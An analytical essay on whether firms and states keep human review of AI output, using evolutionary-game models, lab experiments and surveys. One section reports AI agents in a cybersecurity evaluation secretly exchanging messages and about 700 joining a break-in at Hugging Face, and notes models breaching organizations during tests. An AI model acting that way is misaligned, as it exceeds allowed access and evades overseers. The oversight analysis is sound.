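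Better AI makes the market more fragile well before it makes review unprofitable. The tipping point rises from 57% to 95% as the error rate falls from 3% to 1.8%.

### Lenders that keep their own skill

Assuming that all lenders share a single pool of skill is pessimistic, because a lender that never stopped reviewing would presumably still have good reviewers. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* compares shared and individual skill among people who work either with AI or without it. With a shared average skill, both high and low AI use were stable when the benefit of AI lay between 0.33 and 0.92, on a scale where fully skilled unaided work earns 1. When each person had their own skill, and skill changed about as fast as people switched, the range shrank to between 0.79 and 0.96. People who kept working without AI stayed good at it, so others still had a reason to copy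 them. Applying the paper's approximation to the lenders lowers the tipping point from 86% to about 71%.

Returning is still hard for anyone who has stopped. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, considers one person who gives up AI in a population that relies on it. This person starts with almost no skill and must regain enough to attract imitators before going back to AI. Whether a population can return therefore depends on how quickly people relearn, while how quickly they forget affects how easily the population becomes dependent on AI.

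In Lambiotte's simulations, a temporary rise in the benefit of AI from 0.6 to 1.2, such as a period of low prices, left the population dependent on AI if it lasted longer than about 16 rounds of decisions, or about four months if people reconsider their use of AI once a week. The outcome also depended on who had the skill. Populations with the same AI use (70%) and average skill (0.6) ended in opposite states because a unit of skill counted about three times as much in someone still working without AI as in an AI user. An industry full of former loan officers may therefore be less secure than its average skill suggests.

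Relearning may also slow down as AI improves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that decides how far to keep a worker engaged in a task that AI can do. In the model, the maximum share of the skill gap that the worker can close in one period is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the AI's reliability. Raising reliability from 98% to 99% roughly halves that maximum.

### Whether reviewing counts as practice

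In the skill equation for lenders, reviewing is practice that maintains people's skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) claims nearly the reverse, that "oversight degrades the overseer." It argues that someone who approves an AI agent's work no longer does that work, and so loses the knowledge needed to judge it. The paper traces the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases it can't handle.

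Their paper reviews other people's evidence and reports no new data. Users who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers supervising coding agents relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Early evidence from brain recordings shows weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

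Some of this shows lapses of attention, which a break or a change of task might fix, and the essay writers weren't overseeing anything. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a medical finding that comes closer to a loss of skill. After 12 weeks of colonoscopies with AI assistance, endoscopists' detection rate for adenomas, which can become cancerous, was 21% lower when they worked without the AI. But they had used AI to assist their own examinations, so the result doesn't settle what happens to someone who approves or stops an AI's decisions.

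Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must follow as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Their reply explains why overseeing agents is demanding, but it doesn't show how long the damage lasts.

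Even a modest effect would matter to the lenders. If review by every lender kept skill at only 0.8, Δ would be −0.08 and review would decline. Full review is stable only if it keeps skill above 0.86.

A common proposal is to have people regularly work without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, compares this to requiring pilots to fly regularly without autopilot. According to *The enrichment paradox*, requiring people to do 20% of tasks unaided would preserve most of their capability. The result in the lending model is less encouraging. If staff at every lender decided a fifth of cases themselves, skill would follow 0.2 + 0.8x instead of x, and the tipping point would fall only from 86% to 82%. Unaided practice would help more if it built skill that reviewing doesn't.

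Poor review could also make the AI's mistakes harder to see. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that a system has done well. If tired reviewers approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals may produce more output like that. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility they have not measured.

### What a quiet period teaches

As reviewers lose skill, they catch fewer errors, which can make the AI look better. At an error rate of 2%, fully skilled reviewers catch errors in 1.4% of periods. If their skill halves, that figure falls to 0.7%, and a manager who counts only caught errors may conclude that the AI has improved and that the lender needs fewer reviewers.

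*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026), a preliminary theoretical paper, describes a related way for confidence and danger to rise together. People in the model have unaided ability and a "debt" of AI-assisted work that they could not reproduce, check or correct themselves. They estimate the risk of an AI failure from how often failures have occurred recently. Each quiet period lowers their estimate, so they hand more work to AI, their ability declines and their debt grows. The true probability of a crisis rises with the ratio of debt to ability and eventually exceeds the probability people perceive. The name and the idea come partly from the economist Hyman Minsky's account of how calm markets encourage dangerous borrowing.

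The result holds only if people learn in this naive way. Someone who understood that risk grows with dependence might not be reassured by a year without incident. Meng also assumes that the debt compounds faster than ability depreciates, and that growing confidence raises AI use by more than the declining quality of AI reduces it. Meng leaves this last assumption for future research to test.

An AI failure doesn't necessarily bring people back to unaided work either. If they have to meet an output target and value current output more than regaining their skill, they respond to the failure by using more AI. A lender with a backlog of applications might buy a second AI system to check the first, since hiring and training loan officers would take months.

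### Scrutiny that arrives late

Outside pressure might change that choice. Let m be the public and regulatory attention paid to unreviewed decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1. It follows the share of non-reviewers with a delay:

dm/dt = ε[(1 − x) − m].

At an error rate of 1%, with full attention worth 1 per period to a reviewer, skill held constant and no other outside pressure,

Δ = −0.5 + m.

The only steady mix is m = 0.5 and x = 0.5. If attention adjusted instantly, Δ would be 0.5 − x, as in the market where customers pay a premium for review, and the share would move straight to one half. Delay makes it overshoot. For small departures u and v from the mix,

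du/dt = 0.25v and dv/dt = −ε(u + v),

which gives λ² + ελ + 0.25ε = 0, or

λ = [−ε ± √(ε² − ε)]/2.

When ε is below 1, the number under the square root is negative, so the market swings around the mix. The −ε/2 term makes the swings shrink. When ε is 1 or more, a market near the mix returns to it without repeated swings.

| Speed of attention (ε) | Time from one peak to the next | Size of each swing relative to the last |
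|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 42 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 126 | 53% |

Larger swings behave similarly. With ε = 0.1, a market that starts with 90% reviewers and attention at 0.1 falls to about 21% reviewers after 14 units of time, rises to 61% after 36, and then settles towards 50%. With ε = 0.01, fewer than one lender in ten thousand still reviews at the low point. A market of a hundred lenders would therefore have no reviewers left to copy by the time attention rises.

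The swings shrink because attention fades unless something renews it, which acts like friction on a pendulum. Under the pasture equation of Weitz and colleagues, the same payoffs would produce endless swings, because attention would keep growing while fewer than half of lenders reviewed and shrinking while more than half did. Tilman and colleagues offer a different explanation for the damping. In their model, cycles occur only when the incentive to follow others is stronger than the incentive to change first, and for lenders the two are equal at any given level of attention. They find that fishing a shared stock also settles down for this reason, although it looks like a natural case of boom and bust.

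Shared expectations could supply the missing incentive. If they add 0.6(x − 0.5) to Δ, reviewing becomes more attractive as others take it up, and the swings never die out when ε is below 0.15. Weak enforcement may have a similar effect. In *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons*, when punishment is light and there is little inspection, users keep alternating between protecting a shared resource when it is depleted and exploiting it when it recovers.

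### The response to the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, may be a case of scrutiny following failure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

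Developers then became more cautious. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

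None of these measures is human review as defined here. A pause stops the AI altogether, and an outside evaluator can examine a company's systems without approving each action. People could hardly have approved all of the agents' exchanges, since reading 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would take about 1,170 hours. Automated monitoring, in which software watches the agents and blocks suspicious actions, can keep up with that volume, but it doesn't give a person the chance to stop each action. If the public and regulators give as much credit for automated monitoring as for human review, scrutiny will push companies towards whichever is cheaper. Companies could then become much more careful while the share of reviewers continued to fall.

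The episode fits the upward part of a swing, but it also fits simpler explanations. OpenAI may just have learned from its own failure. Anthropic also had its own failures to respond to, since its models had breached three organizations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Changes in the technology alone could also justify tighter controls, since OpenAI had warned that its next model might reach a critical level of cyber capability, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026).

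The scrutiny model makes a more specific prediction, that controls loosen again as attention fades and tighten after the next failure, with smaller swings each time. Testing this would require records of attention and human review at many companies over several incidents.

### Failures that cannot be undone

Weitz and colleagues note that the environment in their model can always recover from near depletion. The scrutiny model likewise allows any number of failures before a market reaches its stable mix. If one failure could end the process, for example by destroying the industry or killing many people, the important quantity is the total risk that builds up before and after the market settles.

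Suppose the chance of such a failure is 1% per unit of time when nobody reviews, and falls in proportion to the errors reviewers catch. Over 100 units, the probability of at least one irreversible failure is 63% with no review, 48% at the stable mix and 26% under full review. A market can therefore return to its stable mix after every small disturbance and still have almost an even chance of such a failure. Slower attention raises the risk if the market starts with plenty of reviewers, because it leaves a longer period with hardly any review.

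In the model, attention also depends on how many lenders skip review, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In practice, attention often follows visible harm, so small failures can serve as warnings. But if the first serious failure is irreversible, scrutiny comes too late to prevent it.

Skill can also disappear permanently. In the lending equation, skill starts to recover, even from zero, as soon as some lenders review. *The enrichment paradox* instead assumes that people need some existing capability to learn. If the last competent loan officers had retired without training anyone, lenders might be willing to pay for human review again but have nobody who could do it or teach it.

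## Do real firms and states behave as these models assume?

The replicator equation assumes that organizations with higher payoffs grow faster or attract imitators. Economists have tested the growth assumption on ordinary firms. The evidence on imitation is thinner, and for AI it comes mostly from people and programs in artificial markets.

### Do better firms grow faster?

*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) examines 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the UK and the US between 2000 and 2007. It starts from a replicator equation in which a firm gains market share if its productivity, measured as value added per employee, is above its industry's average. Productivity varied widely within industries, so markets had large differences to select on. In the typical British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the average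 was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it.

An industry can become more productive because its firms improve or because its more productive firms employ a larger share of the workers. In the median industry, nearly all productivity growth came from improvement inside firms. The shift of workers towards more productive firms accounted for 10% of the growth in France, 9% in the US and 6% in the UK. In Germany the figure was −1%, meaning that workers moved slightly towards less productive firms.

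Productivity had a somewhat stronger link to sales growth, explaining 14% to 19% of the variation in firms' sales growth, depending on the country. *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (2010), an earlier study of French and Italian firms by Secchi and co-authors, had put the figure at only 3% to 5%. It also found that more efficient firms stayed more profitable for years without growing much faster.

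Selection may still matter in the long run despite the low percentage. Luck averages out over time, so a small advantage that lasts can determine which firms survive even if luck dominates in any given year. Changes in productivity provided almost all of the explanatory power and its level almost none, which is a bigger problem for the replicator equation. A firm that became 1% more productive typically sold about 0.2% more that year, but remaining more productive brought no further growth.

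If dropping human review made a lender 5% more productive, its sales would, on these figures, rise by an extra 1% once. If such lenders held 10% of the market, their share would rise to about 10.1% and stay there. Under the replicator equation, the extra 1% growth would recur every year, and their share would reach about 15% after fifty years. Lenders that skip review could therefore earn more than reviewers for a long time without displacing them.

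This result deserves caution, partly because the firms were manufacturers and the data end long before companies used AI agents. Dosi and colleagues also couldn't tell a bankruptcy from a gap in the records, so they didn't measure selection through failure, which is how a rare, very expensive mistake would remove a lender. They suggest that selection may be stronger within narrower markets than their industry categories reveal, since a small Fiat doesn't compete with a Ferrari. Two lenders in the same town compete much more directly. But they also expect that factors missing from their analysis made productivity look more important than it was.

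These findings are about growth, so they don't measure β, the selection intensity, which describes how payoffs affect copying. The equivalent for growth is a number that multiplies Δ. Reducing it slows selection and makes other influences matter more. If selection were a tenth as strong at an error rate of 1%, reviewers would take 88 time units to fall from 90% of the market to 10%, instead of about nine. If lenders also experimented at a rate of 0.01, about 16% would still review in the long run, compared with 2% in the original example.

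### Copying and planning

Copying could make up for weak selection. If most improvement happens inside firms, practices probably spread because firms change what they do rather than because firms that already use them gain market share. But the improvement Dosi and colleagues measured inside firms includes invention and learning from experience as well as imitation, and their data can't separate the three. The data also don't show whether a firm would copy a rival's decision to stop checking an AI system, which the firm might not know about.

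Managers may also think ahead. A bank considering whether to drop review can estimate its future losses, ask its lawyers and run a trial without waiting to see which competitor does best. In a footnote to their model of regulators and AI companies, Bova and colleagues concede that large companies may be more rational and forward-looking than small ones and less likely to learn by imitation. They still consider evolutionary game theory "a useful first approximation", partly because of its close ties to agent-based models and reinforcement learning. Elsewhere they argue that nobody knows in advance what a new AI technology will be worth, so companies and regulators will explore and copy whoever does well.

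They partly tested whether this matters by also working out what perfectly rational regulators and companies would do. With bounties, the result was the same as under imitation. With payments that regulators lose if they miss an unsafe company, rational regulators would all be diligent wherever diligence deters companies, but some imitators remained lax.

Foresight makes little difference to the basic lending model either, at least in a large market. It matters more if a lender's current choice affects its later payoffs. After the long hiring freeze, for example, imitators gave up review because reviewers' skill had fallen to 0.75. If each lender's skill instead depended only on its own practice and recovered at the same speed, a lender that returned to full review would lose money for about six units of time but be ahead overall after about twelve and a half. A lender that planned that far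 ahead would keep reviewing.

But planning can also lead firms to drop human review sooner. A lender that expects its AI's error rate to fall from 2% to 1% next year has little reason to train loan officers now, even though they would still be worth their cost today.

How strongly payoffs drive imitation is also uncertain. Bova and colleagues set this strength, β, so that a player is at least 90% likely to adopt a strategy whose payoff is one standard deviation higher than its own. They judged this reasonable given the high stakes rather than measuring how companies behave, and their results held up at 75% and 95%.

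### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a version of the AI race in pairs, each person acting as a company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

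Two safe players earned 1 unit each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one played safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level. The loser faced no risk, but a winner who had always played unsafe lost everything with a probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had played unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

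Players had strong reasons to be safe in the two riskier versions of the race, provided both of them were. The last column of the table covers play from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Two players who are always safe expect | Two players who are always unsafe expect | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 64% |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 56% |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 56% |

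Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play safe more often when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play.

The researchers added the 10% version after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Participants played unsafe more often in that version. But it ran later than the others, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. Once the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

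The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 choices by 338 people. Most clearly, people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. If a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 1.8, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%. In a separate analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the multiplier was only about 1.3 and not quite statistically significant. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these results don't establish cause and effect. An opponent may have played unsafe in response to something the participant did earlier.

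The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely significant in one of the two most complete analyses and not significant in the other. If the participant had just played unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with players who were ahead more likely to play unsafe again.

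Even so, the reaction to an opponent's last move suggests that review could disappear in a way that the replicator equation leaves out. In the lending model, a lender copies a rival because the rival earned more. The participants seem to have responded to what the opponent did, well before anyone knew whether it would benefit the opponent. If lenders behaved like that, one lender's decision to drop review could spread even in a market where reviewers earn more.

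### What the fitted numbers mean

To interpret the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One always plays safe, and another always plays unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. They set μ, the rate of random changes in strategy, at 0.05 and found that the model matched the experiment best when β was 0.01.

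Because the payoffs in this game were large, even a β of 0.01 can make players clearly favour the better strategy. A player who compares two strategies that differ by 10 units adopts the better one 52% of the time, but this rises to 73% if they differ by 100, the value of the prize. The experiment doesn't show which β applies to lenders. If a lender responds to a difference of 0.5 in the lending example as strongly as the participants responded to 50 units, its β is 1, not 0.01. Those two values led to very different outcomes in the earlier market of ten lenders.

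A noisy model fits the participants' behavior better than one with strong selection. With a β of 2, the model predicts that nearly everyone plays unsafe when the risk is low and that unsafe play nearly disappears when the risk is 90%, but participants did neither.

The experiment doesn't show that participants imitated successful strategies. Each person played one race against one opponent, and nobody could see which strategies were earning more in the other pairs. The fitted β therefore describes a long process of copying that never took place. The model also had to match only three numbers, the median share of unsafe choices in each version of the game. Weak selection (low β) and frequent random changes (high μ) both push its predictions towards the middle, so a different μ might have led to a different β. And since Fernández Domingos and Han chose the four strategies after seeing how people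 played, a good match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

### A market of AI agents

Selection was much stronger in an experiment where the competitors were AI agents. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave twenty agents the same hard multiplication and subtraction problems for 25 rounds. All ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. The new agent's prompt was copied from one of the five most profitable survivors and randomly reworded.

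In one market, an agent paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer but could write any amount at no charge. In another, an agent paid no fine for wrong answers but paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produced. A control version had no money and replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, last round |
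|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 160 |
| Control | 38% | 67% | 383 |

The agents didn't know the rules, remembered nothing between rounds and never learned whether an answer was right. Accuracy fell without anyone having to intend it. Prompts that led to short answers survived longer, and short answers were usually wrong because the agents hadn't worked through the arithmetic. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the agents at the end descended from the same one of the original twenty. Accuracy also rose in the control, though not significantly. Rewording a prompt may tend to produce more careful agents, so Pilgrim and colleagues compare both markets with the control as well as with the first round.

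This clearly demonstrates Alchian's point that competition can shape behaviour without anyone understanding why it works, but the result follows almost directly from the prices. In the terms of the lending model, one market charges only for errors and the other only for checking. Careful agents in the final rounds used 283 more tokens than careless ones and gave 84 percentage points more correct answers. If a market charged for tokens and also fined errors, being careful would pay whenever the fine per error exceeded the price of roughly 337 tokens. Whether agents would evolve to be careful in such a market is untested.

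The designers also made selection far stronger than Dosi and colleagues found it to be among manufacturers. With token charges, about two of the twenty agents went bankrupt each round, and copies of the best performers immediately replaced them. Real firms don't fail and reproduce at that rate, but AI agents inside a firm might. If a lender runs hundreds of agents, keeps the cheapest and copies their prompts, it could end up with agents that no longer pass doubtful cases to a loan officer, even though no manager decided to reduce review. The replicator equation may describe this competition among agents better than competition among the firms that own them.

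### How much organizations check

The best-known figures on human review of AI output come from a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in March 2025. According to IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows*, 27% of respondents whose organizations used generative AI said that employees checked everything it produced before use, for example before a customer saw a chatbot's reply. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that 30% said few outputs were reviewed, which IDM explains meant a fifth or less. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say that employees checked everything.

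These answers describe organizations, as the models do, but each comes from one employee who may not know what happens in other departments. About 43% of respondents gave an answer between the two extremes or didn't know, so the division into reviewers and non-reviewers is rough. The model in which each organization chooses a level of review from 0 to 1 seems closer to reality than the two-type model.

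The differences between industries roughly match what the lending model predicts, since a law firm can lose a lot from one bad document. But clients and professional rules may also require review regardless of the cost. A single survey can't separate these explanations or show whether review is becoming more or less common. That would require following the same organizations over several years and recording both their profits and how much they review.

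Large companies are handing more work to AI agents. In McKinsey's survey for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents at organizations with revenue above $1 billion said theirs was scaling up its use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organizations stayed at 22%. If the number of reviewers doesn't grow as fast as the number of AI decisions, people will check a smaller share of those decisions even if policy doesn't change.

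Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. This suggests that AI hasn't yet created large profit differences between most firms, so competition may have little to select on. Tinkoff and colleagues classify 6% of respondents as high performers, who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and call its effect significant. ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that these firms are more likely than others to build human validation into their AI processes.

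That is evidence against the claim that review holds firms back, but it doesn't refute it. High performers also redesign their work more thoroughly and have more committed leaders, either of which might explain their results. Perhaps they can also afford more checking. And a firm that validates a few important outputs may do more human validation than its rivals while still leaving most decisions to AI.

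A firm's policy can also differ from what its employees do. In a survey by Glean, a company that sells AI software for workplaces, 69% of AI users admitted to handing in AI-generated work that they hadn't reviewed, didn't fully understand or couldn't have defended if asked. The question combines three failings, so the share who skipped review must be lower, and a single lapse presumably counts. Glean also has an interest in making the problem look serious. Still, many of these individuals may work for organizations that would tell McKinsey they check all AI output.

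### States and weapons

States fit the models less well than firms do. There are few of them, and perhaps only two or three matter most in a given arms race. They rarely disappear, so a practice can spread among them only if governments change their policies. They keep much of what they do secret, and they can negotiate with one another.

Human control of weapons illustrates all of this. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) describe a 2012 US Department of Defense directive as arguably the first official policy on the subject. It required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US avoided the word "control" because it might imply that a weapon needs constant human input. Under the directive, people exercise much of this judgment before the weapon is used, when they design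 and test it and train its operators. A weapon that can't complete an attack as its operator intended must either stop or request further instructions.

It is hard to say whether a state with this policy counts as a reviewer. A person may think carefully about when a weapon should fire but not approve each shot. Conversely, a US delegation to international talks pointed out that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every recommended strike exercises little judgment, even with complete formal control. The same is true of the loan officer who clicks "approve" without reading. Neither counting approvals nor inspecting the weapon would reveal how much human oversight there is.

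Foreign governments see even less. Firlej and Taeihagh note that some military rules, such as the rules of engagement, are classified and may give more detail about what operators have to do. A government can therefore easily believe that a rival has dropped human review when it hasn't. Suppose two states both start with human review and then do whatever they believe the other did last. Each has a 5% chance per period of wrongly concluding that a rival that reviews has stopped, and never makes the opposite mistake. On average, it takes about 30 periods for both to stop reviewing, and after that neither ever resumes. If mistakes were equally likely in both directions, each state would review half the time in the long run, however rare the mistakes were.

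In this example, suspicion is enough to make both states drop review, even if neither gains anything by it. The race experiment suggests that people respond to a rival's moves in this way, although its participants could see exactly what their opponent had done.

Ordinary game theory, in which each side plans ahead, may suit states better than replicator dynamics. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several recent models of international technology races, which examine how uncertainty, information and strategic competition can lead to risky deployment or too little investment in safety. A government that plans ahead can still decide to drop human review, especially if it cares more about its position relative to a rival than about its own mistakes.

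The same government can also reach opposite conclusions in different fields. While the US Department of Defense was requiring human judgment over weapons, the Department of Transportation published guidance that no longer assumed a vehicle needs a human driver, though some American states had passed laws requiring a human safety driver. The states resemble the population in the models more closely than the great powers do, because there are more of them, their laws are public and they can copy one another without fear of attack.

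Unlike imitating lenders, the great powers can agree to change course together. The two lenders in the duopoly could restore review only if they happened to resume it in the same month, but two states could coordinate such a change by treaty. The treaty would work only if each state could check that the other's operators were making real decisions, and if both were content to be safer without gaining an advantage.
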